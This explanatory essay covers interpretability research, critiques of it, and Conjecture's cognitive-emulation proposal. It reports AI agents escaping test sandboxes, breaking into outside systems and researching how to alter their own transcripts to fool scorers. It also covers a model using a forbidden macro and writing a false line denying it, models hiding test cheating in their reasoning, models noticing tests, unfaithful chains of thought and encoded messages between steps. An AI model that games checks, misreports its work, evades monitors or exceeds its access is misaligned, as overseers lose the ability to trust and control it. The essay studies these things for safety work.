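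Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in the 2026 game, although they had done well in an earlier one with human auditors. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a round-up of papers from March 2025, lists them and analysis of the training data as the two most effective techniques in that earlier game. One team that could only converse with the model failed. To explain the difference, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching for the invented documents. In previous research, AI auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its training data included those documents. In the 2026 game, auditors with access to only the first stage of the training data often found the documents almost immediately by ordinary search, and the new tool gave them no further advantage. The tool is most useful when the cause of a problem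 is rare in the data or absent from it.

The tool's descriptions also contain many false statements. One mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the text the model was reading. Researchers can catch an error like this by checking the text, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning this way. They therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust statements more when they recur at several points in a text. They also try to use other methods to confirm their findings.

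### Thinking outside the network

Suppose a researcher has completely explained the maze robot's network and found that the robot turns wherever it sees a chalk arrow. The explanation is correct, but it isn't enough to predict the robot's route, because the robot drew the arrows itself on earlier trips. The researcher also needs to know what is on the walls and how it came to be there.

In his MIT talk, Leahy argued that AGI would present this problem on a much larger scale. His argument runs roughly as follows:

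1. An AGI will act on its environment, learn as it goes, and do much of its thinking outside the network, for example in notes and tools.
2. Predicting such a system therefore requires a model of its environment.
3. An AGI will also reflect on its own thinking, so predicting it requires a theory of how it thinks and learns.
4. Mechanistic interpretability explains only the network.

It follows that even a complete explanation of the network would leave out much of what people need to know.

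When Leahy posted the talk in August 2023, readers disagreed about the first premise. One thought that an AGI would keep its thinking inside, because sending data back and forth is slow and improving itself would be more efficient. Leahy strongly disagreed, but acknowledged that this was a crux and that he might be wrong. Another reader asked where an AGI ends and its environment begins, since one could draw the line around the program, the computers, the data centre or even the organisation that runs them. Leahy replied that this illustrated his point, and that studying "just the model" in isolation was tempting but would not be good enough in the long term. A third reader pointed out that existing systems could already write and call their own software, or call other companies' systems.

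Thinking outside the network may be easier to oversee than thinking inside it, which weakens Leahy's argument. Nanda told Wiblin that language models need to write down their reasoning on hard problems because a model with 100 layers can take at most about 100 steps in sequence before it produces the next word, and in practice more like 5 or 10. By writing a word and reading it back, the model can start again from the first layer using that result, and so carry out millions of steps. Leahy was right that capable systems would do a great deal of their thinking outside the network, but much of that thinking is in English, which people can read.

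Nanda also warned that this convenience is fragile. The written reasoning does not always match what the model does. For example, a model asked whether magnesium has a higher atomic number than aluminium, and then the reverse, may answer yes both times and give a plausible argument for each. In another experiment, OpenAI researchers trained a model so that its reasoning no longer mentioned cheating on programming tests, but the model still cheated quite often.

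The agents of 2026 provide a better test than anything Leahy or his readers had. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the events from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and from a message board the agents had used. They could not query the main model involved. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

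This fits Leahy's description well. The agents had coordinated through a message board, and anyone who studied only the network would have missed that coordination. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running. But the agents had also researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. Henry concludes that investigators need some way to read the model itself, since they otherwise depend on what it writes. The agents' interest in their own transcripts is also a modest example of the reflection Leahy had in mind.

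Three other incidents had causes both inside and outside the network. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests after a mistake in another company's test environment gave them internet access. Studying the network would not have revealed that mistake, but Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so correcting the settings would not have prevented the unauthorised actions the model took.

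Sometimes the transcript alone can't explain an agent's behaviour, because the explanation lies almost entirely inside the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Its descriptions referred to deception, which looked alarming, but only at the point where it gave the answer. A second method, which traces how features influence the output, showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied mostly on its own result.

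Reading a network in this way is much harder for an agent that works for hours. Nanda and colleagues found that most interpretability techniques work poorly with complex environments and long chains of reasoning. Anthropic's text tool writes about 500 tokens, or word fragments, for each transcript token it examines. Reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would therefore produce about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read much longer transcripts this way. In real audits they have to choose which parts to read, so they could easily miss the important one.

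Meanwhile, models are becoming better at thinking without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This goes against Leahy's first premise, since more of the thinking is moving back into the network. He was right that nobody can understand an agent from its network alone. But if agents can alter the external record and leave more and more out of it, people who want to understand them need interpretability more than they did in 2023.

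### Who would use the results

Leahy's remaining argument concerned incentives. An AI company can use knowledge of how a network works to oversee the network or to make it more capable. Leahy thought that existing institutions had no incentive to pass up capability gains or to submit to monitoring and control. He concluded that most interpretability research would be used to increase capabilities rather than to improve oversight, and that by default its net effect would probably be dangerous.

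Leahy also made a charge of safety-washing, which means making a company look safer than it is, and used Chris Olah's team at Anthropic as his example. He called the team's research brilliant but extremely early, and thought that for the time being it did more to help companies like Anthropic appear safe than to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He blamed much of the problem on poor coordination and the dangers of publishing while companies were racing one another. Leahy was not a neutral observer, because his own company was by then promoting a different approach.

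One can reply that AI companies hardly need interpretability to advance. Nanda told Wiblin that the past decade's progress had come from giving simple methods huge amounts of data and computing power, with little thought about what happened inside the models. Leahy and Alfour later made much the same complaint in their roadmap. If so, publishing interpretability research can't speed the companies up much, since even banning it would barely slow them down.

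Interpretability has nevertheless clearly helped researchers build better models in some cases. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several in defence of the field. In 2013 two researchers used a new method for explaining image classifiers to build one of the best classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in a text, led to better designs for a rival type of network. Other research on what happens inside image models also improved those models.

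Potts could not point to a comparable success in safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, mechanistic interpretability played no part. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on intensive testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests began to fail. The public evidence in August 2025 looked much as Leahy had predicted two years earlier.

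A partial insight is often enough to improve a model, because developers can try a change, measure the result and keep it if the score goes up, without understanding the rest of the network. Showing that a network has no dangerous goal requires understanding the rest too, since the goal might be there. Incomplete interpretability can therefore be useful for capabilities well before anyone can rely on it for safety, even in a company with good intentions.

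More evidence of interpretability's use in oversight has appeared since Potts wrote. Anthropic used its text tool in audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. In one training task, Mythos Preview used a macro, a programming shortcut, after being told not to, then added a line to its program saying it hadn't. Anyone reading the code could have caught the false statement, but the tool's descriptions also indicated that the line was meant to mislead the grader.

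The tool also revealed a weakness in Anthropic's own safety tests, whose good results count for less if the model recognises that it is being tested. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the tool's descriptions suggested that Claude had recognised the test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

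These percentages are rough measurements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each response and counted the response if the description of any one point mentioned a test, so the percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. As a check, they rewrote the test questions to sound more like real requests, and the percentages fell, as expected, or stayed the same. The tool also missed some cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the tool detected that suspicion.

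A company that cared only about appearances would have little reason to publish results that cast doubt on its own tests, which counts against the simplest form of the safety-washing charge. But Leahy also doubted that companies would accept control, and there is less evidence against that doubt. Anthropic's announcement of the tool describes audits and repairs, but no release that the company delayed or cancelled because of a finding. Correcting the training data behind the Russian answers made the product better as well as easier to trust, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if safety and profit conflicted.

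Public summaries of interpretability research can also leave out its limitations. On its website, Anthropic says it has techniques that "allow us to understand models' inner workings in plain language". It doesn't mention there that the descriptions often contain false statements, or that auditors who used them in the published game usually failed. The announcement itself gives these limitations, but someone who read only the shorter version could become overconfident, even though nobody intended to deceive them.

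Researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found activity that appeared to reflect the emotions in the photographs, because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. The paper reports that popular interpretability methods, like sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. It recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against rival explanations. Without such checks, a sincere safety team could reassure its own company with a meaningless result.

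### Help without a guarantee

By 2025 some of the field's leading researchers had given up the hope that Leahy was criticising. Wiblin summarised Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability. *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees that some people want, and had come to expect a high chance of a moderate benefit instead of a small chance of an enormous one. He argued that a tool that finds deceptive models with medium reliability would still be very valuable as one of several safeguards whose gaps do not all overlap.

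Anthropic's team moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Translating activity into text was going better. Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on models in use on tools of this kind, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Leahy had doubted that companies would use interpretability for oversight at all, so this is some of the best evidence against him, and it comes from the team he had accused of providing cover.

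*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a continuing debate between researchers who test their methods on practical safety tasks and those who still want to understand networks fully, from the bottom up. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives some support to the bottom-up approach. He helped find the best-known early example of superposition, but now thinks that he and others misread it. He retrained InceptionV1, one of the networks in Conjecture's polytope experiments, with improvements that engineers have since made to such networks. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to at least 99%. From preliminary studies of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons' separate responses have one main function.

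If Cammarata is right, Conjecture's team spent much of 2022 on a difficulty that was partly a fault of the networks it had to study, and its eight months of work on them were a poor guide to how far interpretability could go. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. Knowing what each neuron does also doesn't fully explain how a network behaves. The maze robot might have one clear neuron for green lamps and another for exits, and a researcher would still have to find out which of them guides the robot when the green lamp isn't at the exit.

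Leahy and Nanda therefore agree that interpretability will not provide a guarantee in time, but they disagree about what to do instead. Nanda expects competition to push companies into deploying powerful networks before anyone understands them, so he wants as many partial safeguards as possible. Conjecture looked for a way to build AI whose important steps people would understand from the start.

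## What a cognitive emulation is

Conjecture wanted its systems to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A human player notices threats, remembers similar positions, works out a few likely replies, and can explain most of this afterwards. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person, but it evaluates positions with a neural network, and nobody can get that kind of explanation from it.

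A cognitive emulation, or CoEm, would have to reach its answers by the kinds of steps people use, and people would have to understand those steps. Readable code would not be enough. Engineers wrote most of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue by hand and could say what each part was for, but it chose its moves by searching up to 200 million positions a second, which no human does. Conjecture expected building CoEms to be a slower way of reaching AGI. It pointed out that AlphaZero was much stronger than Deep Blue and in some ways simpler, since Deep Blue had needed a lot of specialised human work.

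### Logical emulation and leaks

Conjecture used "emulation" roughly as programmers do. An emulator lets a modern laptop run games written for an old console by reproducing the console's behavior without its circuits. Logical emulation would reproduce the steps of human thought without copying the brain. Conjecture accepted either a neural network or an ordinary program for any given step. For example, where a person would add two prices, the system could use a standard calculator routine, even though brains don't add in binary.

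The company required that a component's outputs and effects match what a human mind would logically do, and that the component not "leak". To programmers, an abstraction is a description of what a component does that lets them use it without knowing how it works inside. The abstraction leaks when something inside affects the result in a way the description leaves out. For example, suppose one component of the maze robot is meant to take a map and return the shortest route to the exit. If it also favours routes that pass green lamps, anyone who relies on the description will sometimes predict the robot's path wrongly. They may not find out for a long time, because the component still returns the shortest route whenever that route passes the lamps.

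Conjecture accepted that many useful functions would need some Magic, but asked builders to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it was and why they needed it. Its model was the programming language Rust. Rust's compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, normally rejects code that might read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. A programmer who has to do something the compiler can't check puts it in a block marked "unsafe", so anyone looking for a memory fault later knows where to start.

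This comparison makes the task look easier than it is. Rust's compiler checks all the unmarked code. In an AI system, the neural networks are easy to identify, but nobody has a tool that can check whether a network does only what its description states. Marking the Magic also doesn't contain its errors. In Rust, a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt data used elsewhere in the program. In a CoEm, a marked network could pass a wrong answer to components that people understand perfectly, and those components would carry the error into the final output.

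### Uploads, language models and imitations

An upload, or "em", would be a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think in the same way as that person. Conjecture thought that uploads appeal to people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, because those people trust the copying process. But the copy would be as hard to understand as a brain. Conjecture wanted the finished system to be understandable, so that people would not have to trust the process that produced it.

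A language model learns from human writing, but training rewards it only for predicting the next word, so it may use any method that predicts well, whether or not people think that way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features led to the answer.

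They found two calculations running side by side. One estimates the size of the sum and arrives at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to one for "a sum ending in 5". The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions.

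Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the copy can miss parts of what the real model does. But in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a way of adding equally unlike schoolbook arithmetic in three other language models. Those models represent numbers as positions on a helix and seem to add by turning one position by the amount of the other, like adding hours on a clock face.

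Language models sometimes take the steps a person would. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas, and these led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step. It also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, and nobody could have told from the answer alone that it was using both routes.

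Telling a language model to imitate a person changes what it writes but doesn't make it use that person's method. A model told to add like a Victorian bank clerk would presumably still run its own two calculations and then describe the clerk's method. Conjecture's "Simulators" post would call the clerk a simulacrum.

Conjecture proposed a test that sounds like a test of imitation, in which replacing the humans in any system, such as an accounts department, with CoEms should not break it or drastically change how it behaves. Conjecture called this a good way to tell a real CoEm from a slightly fancier unaligned AGI. But an AI that imitates humans well might pass for months before doing something no clerk would do, so the test is of little use unless people also know that nothing unaccounted for is happening inside the AI.

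| System | Does it use human-like steps? | Do people understand the steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No | Mostly |
| Brain upload | Yes | No |
| Language model, imitating someone or not | Sometimes | Mostly not |
| Cognitive emulation, as proposed | Yes | Yes, except where marked as Magic |

### The causal trace

In June 2023 Leahy first described a CoEm to the podcast host Spencer Greenberg as no smarter than a human (Clearer Thinking, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, 2023). Greenberg objected that even Deep Blue was superhuman at one thing, and Leahy agreed that "solves problems the way humans solve them" was a better description.

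Leahy then asked him to imagine someone who can't code asking GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for a program. The code might do what the person wanted, something quite different, or something malicious, and the person would have no way to tell. GPT-4 would explain the code if asked, but the explanation would just be more plausible text. Leahy said that people who ask GPT why it did something, delete the reply and ask again often get a completely different reason.

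A CoEm would deliver the program with a causal trace, a record of the reasoning steps that actually produced it. The trace would show what the system considered, what evidence it used and what it decided as a result. The user could "double-click" on any step to see what it was based on, and continue until they reached a cited fact or a simple inference.

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a language model for a program that lists invoices still unpaid after 30 days, and the program leaves out every invoice under £10. Asked why, the model might reply that such small debts aren't worth chasing. That reason is sensible, but it may have had nothing to do with how the model wrote the code, which might instead follow a similar program in its training data. With a causal trace, the shopkeeper could find the step that introduced the £10 limit, such as one where the system looked up the shop's accounting policy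 and found the limit there. If no step called for the limit, it must have come from outside the traced steps.

An accurate record could still contain bad reasoning. The accounting policy might be ten years old, for instance, but the shopkeeper would at least know what to correct. The record also helps only if someone reads it, and Leahy acknowledged that tracing everything behind a complicated product would take a massive amount of work that nobody would want to do every time.

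Leahy insisted on calling CoEms systems rather than models. He meant software with neural networks among its components, not one big network trained on human data. The distinction matters because such software can keep an exact log, in words people can read, of each time it sends a question to a network, stores the reply and passes it to the next component. A single network that goes straight from the request to the finished program leaves only its activations, which interpretability researchers were already struggling to read.

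### The argument from human science

Leahy admitted that all this might sound impossible. He thought it was possible because human science already works this way, and he used his own computer as an example. He doesn't know in detail how it works, but he could ask an engineer at Apple to show him the blueprint of the processor, read a book on the physics of transistors, and check the source code of the operating system. His argument has five steps:

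1. No one person can build a laptop. Thousands of people at Apple, the chip manufacturer TSMC and other companies had to work together.
2. To do that, they had to tell one another what they had worked out, in words, drawings, equations and code.
3. Compared with what goes on inside a brain, these carry very little information. People can also keep only about seven things in mind at once, so whatever they pass on has to be fairly simple.
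4. No step in building the laptop was therefore superhuman or impossible to explain, or other people could not have learned it and built on it.
5. It follows that one can reach the level of human science and engineering using only steps that people can follow.

Leahy contrasted humans with an imaginary species whose children inherit all their parents' memories. Such a species might do science by enormous leaps that it could never teach anyone else. He expected neural networks to learn such leaps unless people built them not to. He used the contrast to argue that human-level intelligence doesn't require these leaps.

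The first two premises are probably uncontroversial. The step from the third to the fourth is weaker, because a very complicated process can produce a very short message. An experienced forager can tell a companion that a mushroom is poisonous without being able to say how she recognised it. Language carries little information at a time, so people's conclusions have to be simple enough to share, but their reasons may be too complicated to put into words.

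People also make things they can't explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the 1970s. Doctors trusted it because their patients felt better, much as people trust an opaque network because it has passed its tests. Leahy's argument fits laptops better than medicine. It also leaves open how hard the explainable route would be, since showing that human science reached its results by such steps doesn't show that a software company could reproduce them in a few years.

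Leahy added that a massive amount of human thinking happens outside the brain, in tools, institutions and conversations. In his MIT talk three months earlier, he had used a similar point about AGI to argue against relying on interpretability. For a CoEm it is an advantage, because the builders design the outside part themselves and can keep it readable. The more work that part does, the less they have to leave to a network.

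### Intuition and the Magic that remains

Greenberg doubted that scientists reason in explicit steps. He suspected that they often follow hunches they can't justify, and that others can inspect their work only once they have run the experiment and have to defend the result.

Leahy said this was largely correct, and was the reason his systems would include neural networks. He thought of intuition as a vast number of tiny rules of thumb working at once, which people compress into language with effort. He thought it could be reproduced cleanly, but that this might take 50 years of research. Large language models already captured most of what a CoEm would need from it. He also thought that people overrate intuition because they like stories about lone geniuses, when most science and engineering happens on paper and between people. He was not completely confident that any of this would work.

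His answer makes a CoEm much easier to build, but it also puts opaque networks at the points where human reasoning is hardest to explain. How much Magic is left depends on how much each network has to do. If a single call to GPT-4 turned the shopkeeper's request into a finished program, the CoEm would be GPT-4 with a log attached. If separate calls listed the requirements, settled what counts as unpaid and wrote one short function at a time, each call would have less room to do something unexpected, and people could check each result. If a language model also decides how to divide up the task, there is Magic in the plan as well as in the steps.

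Greenberg's description of science suggests we could live with this by letting intuition propose ideas and using explicit steps to check them. Chemists don't mind if the idea for a molecule came from a dream, as long as the experiments support it. Similarly, a language model could guess what is wrong with a program, and ordinary software could run the corrected version to see if the fault is gone. This works when an idea is easier to check than to come up with. It helps much less with judging whether an experiment was well designed or a business plan is prudent, because the checker needs intuition too. A second language model could do the checking, but then nobody would fully understand the check either.

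Conjecture did not say how to measure Magic or how much of it a CoEm could contain. Whether a system counts as a CoEm therefore depends a good deal on whether people can believe what language models write about their own reasoning.

### Whether models reason the way they write

Most recent language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three of Claude 3.5 Haiku's chains of thought with what they could trace inside the model. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, it calculated the square root of 64 and used it. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, it wrote that it was using a calculator, though it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

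They then gave it a problem that involved the same cosine and told it that the user had already got 4 as the answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and reported that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to match. In the square-root problem, however, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. A reader who saw only one of these chains of thought would have had trouble telling whether the model had calculated the answer or worked backward from the user's.

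To find out how often this happens, researchers plant hints in multiple-choice questions, select the cases where the hint changed a model's answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and clues in the question's metadata. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size.

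These figures are less exact than they look. Young applied three automatic judging methods to the same cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working but only 28.6% of the time in the answer shown to the user. The working is usually longer, so it has more chances to contain a keyword, but the gap is very large. A trace containing only a model's tidy summary of its reasoning would leave out much of what a user needs to know.

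In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on its answer. They used three methods to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, from unfinished chains of thought. They trained a probe to read the answer from the model's internal activity, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and asked another language model to judge from the text alone whether the first had committed to an answer.

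On MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall, the probe could often find the answer almost from the beginning, while the text continued for a long time as if the question were still open. Ending the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text with similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged much more gradually, both inside the model and in the text. Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the text reader's, with zero meaning that the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference averaged 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was still 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so the text there only partly reflected the model's progress toward an answer.

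Models make some decisions before any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple probe that could in some cases predict whether a model would use a software tool before the model had written a word. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision reversed its behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote a justification for the imposed decision.

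None of these experiments shows which step an answer depended on. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this with puzzles about invented names, in which the model had to write down each intermediate name. A puzzle might state that Dax's friend is Wug and Wug's teacher is Blick, then ask for the teacher of Dax's friend. The researchers also ran a second version in which one step led to a different name, say Fep. They copied the model's internal activity at that name and inserted it into the original run where the model had written "Wug". If the model then gave the name of Fep's teacher, it must have been using the step it had written.

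In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, this worked for 76.9% of steps. Inserting the same activity at a random point worked only 11.3% of the time. Even changing the underlying fact in the puzzle, which should change the answer, worked only 83% of the time, so the method itself probably accounts for many of the failures. The usual test, editing the written step and checking whether the answer changes, gave a higher figure of 88.2%, but a model can follow the edited text even if it had not relied on the original.

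Small gaps add up over a long argument. If 76.9% of steps carried their content, each independently of the others, all the steps in a five-step answer would do so only about 27% of the time (0.769⁵), or about 68% after allowing for the 83% ceiling. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the figure for single steps was only 54.8%, and it fell from 68.4% in two-step puzzles to 29.7% in six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested only these two models on artificial puzzles, and only on runs where the model answered correctly, so the percentages may be quite different for ordinary reasoning.

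### A trace made of language-model steps

These results rule out the simplest version of a causal trace, in which a single model writes out its reasoning and the user treats it as a record. They are less damaging to a system that uses a separate call for each step. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model still has access to the whole question when it writes the fifth step, so it can ignore the first four. A CoEm's builders could give each call only the result of the previous one. If the call that works out which invoices are late never receives the customers' names, the names can't affect its answer. Apart from what the model learned in training, anything that influenced a step would have to be in the recorded input, so the log would be a true causal trace from one step to the next.

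The inside of each call would still be opaque. In some cases the builders could avoid the problem by using ordinary code, for example to add 36 and 59. Young mentions a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a formal program, and conventional software runs the program to get the answer. The program is then the reasoning that produced the answer, regardless of how the model wrote it. The translation remains Magic, and Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions, which are hard to turn into code.

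When a language model has to make the judgment, the builders could at least test it more easily than a long chain of thought. Suppose one step estimates a customer's chance of paying, and its input includes the shopkeeper's own guess. The model might work backwards from the guess, as Claude did with the cosine, and the log would record only that the guess was in the input. But the builders could run the step again without the guess and see if the estimate changed. They could do this for every input to every small step, without having to trust anything the model wrote about itself.

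They would also have to worry about information hidden in the messages passed between steps. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text. Two calls to the same model might share information through their choice of words without someone reading the log noticing anything odd. Limiting each message to a number or a yes or no would leave little room for this, but would make many useful steps impossible.

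The findings of Boppana and colleagues give some reason to use small models as the components. They compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 of different sizes and found that the largest had its answer ready much earlier than the smallest, probably because it had more stored knowledge. A small model that has to work through a question one part at a time is more likely to depend on the steps it writes down. However, the poor results for Qwen3-1.7B suggest that a weak model may also stop following its own steps when a problem gets long.

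### Factored cognition and process supervision

Conjecture did not claim credit for inventing these ideas. It named Ought, a research lab that had worked on them for years, as one of the organisations that had proposed similar ones. Ought was giving talks on what it called factored cognition by May 2018. Its *Factored Cognition* describes the project as an attempt to solve hard problems by combining many small contributions from people or programs that "don't know the big picture". A CoEm that used a separate call for each step would be a system of this kind.

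There was early evidence that dividing up a task could help a language model. *Factored Cognition*, from EleutherAI, the community where Leahy and Black had started out, showed that GPT-3 could solve arithmetic problems it had failed to solve in one go if they were split into simpler parts. But arithmetic is about the easiest thing to divide up, since people have known exactly how to do it for centuries. The method requires someone to break a question into parts that make sense separately, and there may be no good way to do that for a question such as whether to trust a business partner.

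Ought (2022) later distinguished trusting a system because of its outcomes, as developers do when they train a network on its final score, from trusting it because of the process by which it works. The engineers of the James Webb Space Telescope expected it to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted AI systems that people could trust for the same sort of reason, especially for tasks such as predicting a policy's effects over 30 years, where nobody can wait for the outcome. It hoped to limit both black-box computing and the unreadable information passing between components, which is very close to what Conjecture meant by minimising Magic. Conjecture also wanted the steps to be human-like and the whole system's abilities to stay within a roughly human range.

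Process supervision applies part of this idea to training. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compares two ways of training the program that scores a language model's solutions. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. On a set of mathematics problems, the program trained with process supervision did significantly better, even when the researchers counted only final answers. OpenAI did not know whether this result would hold outside mathematics.

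The result was evidence that readable reasoning doesn't always reduce performance. But under process supervision the language model is still a single network, and it is rewarded for writing good steps whether or not it uses them. If the maze robot had to write down its reasons, it could get full reward for "the exit is to the north, so I will go north" while steering by the green lamp. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* therefore treats the method mainly as a way to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour, and its benefits for inner alignment as more speculative. In a CoEm, the software would pass the written step to the next component, which would have no other information to work from.

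Ought also foresaw that anyone building such a system would be tempted to train all the components together on the final result once they worked. Doing so can nearly always improve the overall score, but each component gradually stops doing the job it is described as doing. Ought's example was MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. One of its networks predicts what follows from each move, so it looks like a model of the world. But DeepMind trained all the networks together to win games, so this one need not represent anything that people would recognise as the state of the board. Researchers working on images and language had also begun with structured systems, but abandoned them because end-to-end systems, trained as one piece from input to output, did much better. If Conjecture trained its components together, its software would go on logging every step under the original labels,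 and users could not tell from the log that the labels were no longer accurate.

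## Bounded systems in place of aligned ones

On Clearer Thinking, Greenberg asked Leahy how a readable record of reasoning would make an AI safe. Leahy replied that it would not make the system aligned, and that he did not know how to build an aligned system or even where to start. He used "aligned" to mean that a system reliably does what you want even if you make a mistake. He said that a CoEm asked to shoot you in the foot "takes off the whole leg", whereas an aligned system would refuse and bring you flowers.

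Conjecture intended a CoEm to be bounded rather than aligned. A system is bounded if people can predict its capabilities and keep them under a known limit, whether or not it shares human values. The maze robot that steers for green lamps is not aligned, but if its battery lasts ten minutes and its wheels can't climb stairs, its owner knows it will stay on the same floor, whatever it is steering for. It is harder to put a limit on thinking, because a clever enough robot might work out how to leave the floor by lift.

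Conjecture said in its proposal that it wanted "predictably boundable systems". "Boundable" was more accurate than "bounded" because somebody has to apply the bound and keep it in place. Conjecture wrote in the main text that CoEms would limit systems to a safe range of abilities, but corrected this in a footnote to "allow the user to limit".

### Why a bound looked easier

To align a system, its makers have to work out what people want, even when people express it badly, then get the system to pursue that and confirm that it does. Bounding the system only requires them to know what it can do. A bridge's weight limit, for example, is the same regardless of why a vehicle is crossing. Leahy and Alfour pointed out that engineers routinely predict and bound the effects of bridges, aeroplanes and nuclear reactors before building them.

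But a limit is a claim about everything a system can't do, and tests are bad at establishing that, because a model that fails a problem might still solve it with a better prompt. Forecasts don't help much either. Researchers have found power laws that predict how far a network's loss will fall as it grows, but Conjecture objected that these laws don't predict which abilities will appear. Knowing that the loss will drop from 2.0 to 1.9 isn't enough to work out whether the larger network will be able to write a computer virus. Conjecture hoped to get the limit from the design instead. If people understood each component and kept track of the remaining Magic, they could work out roughly what the whole system could do.

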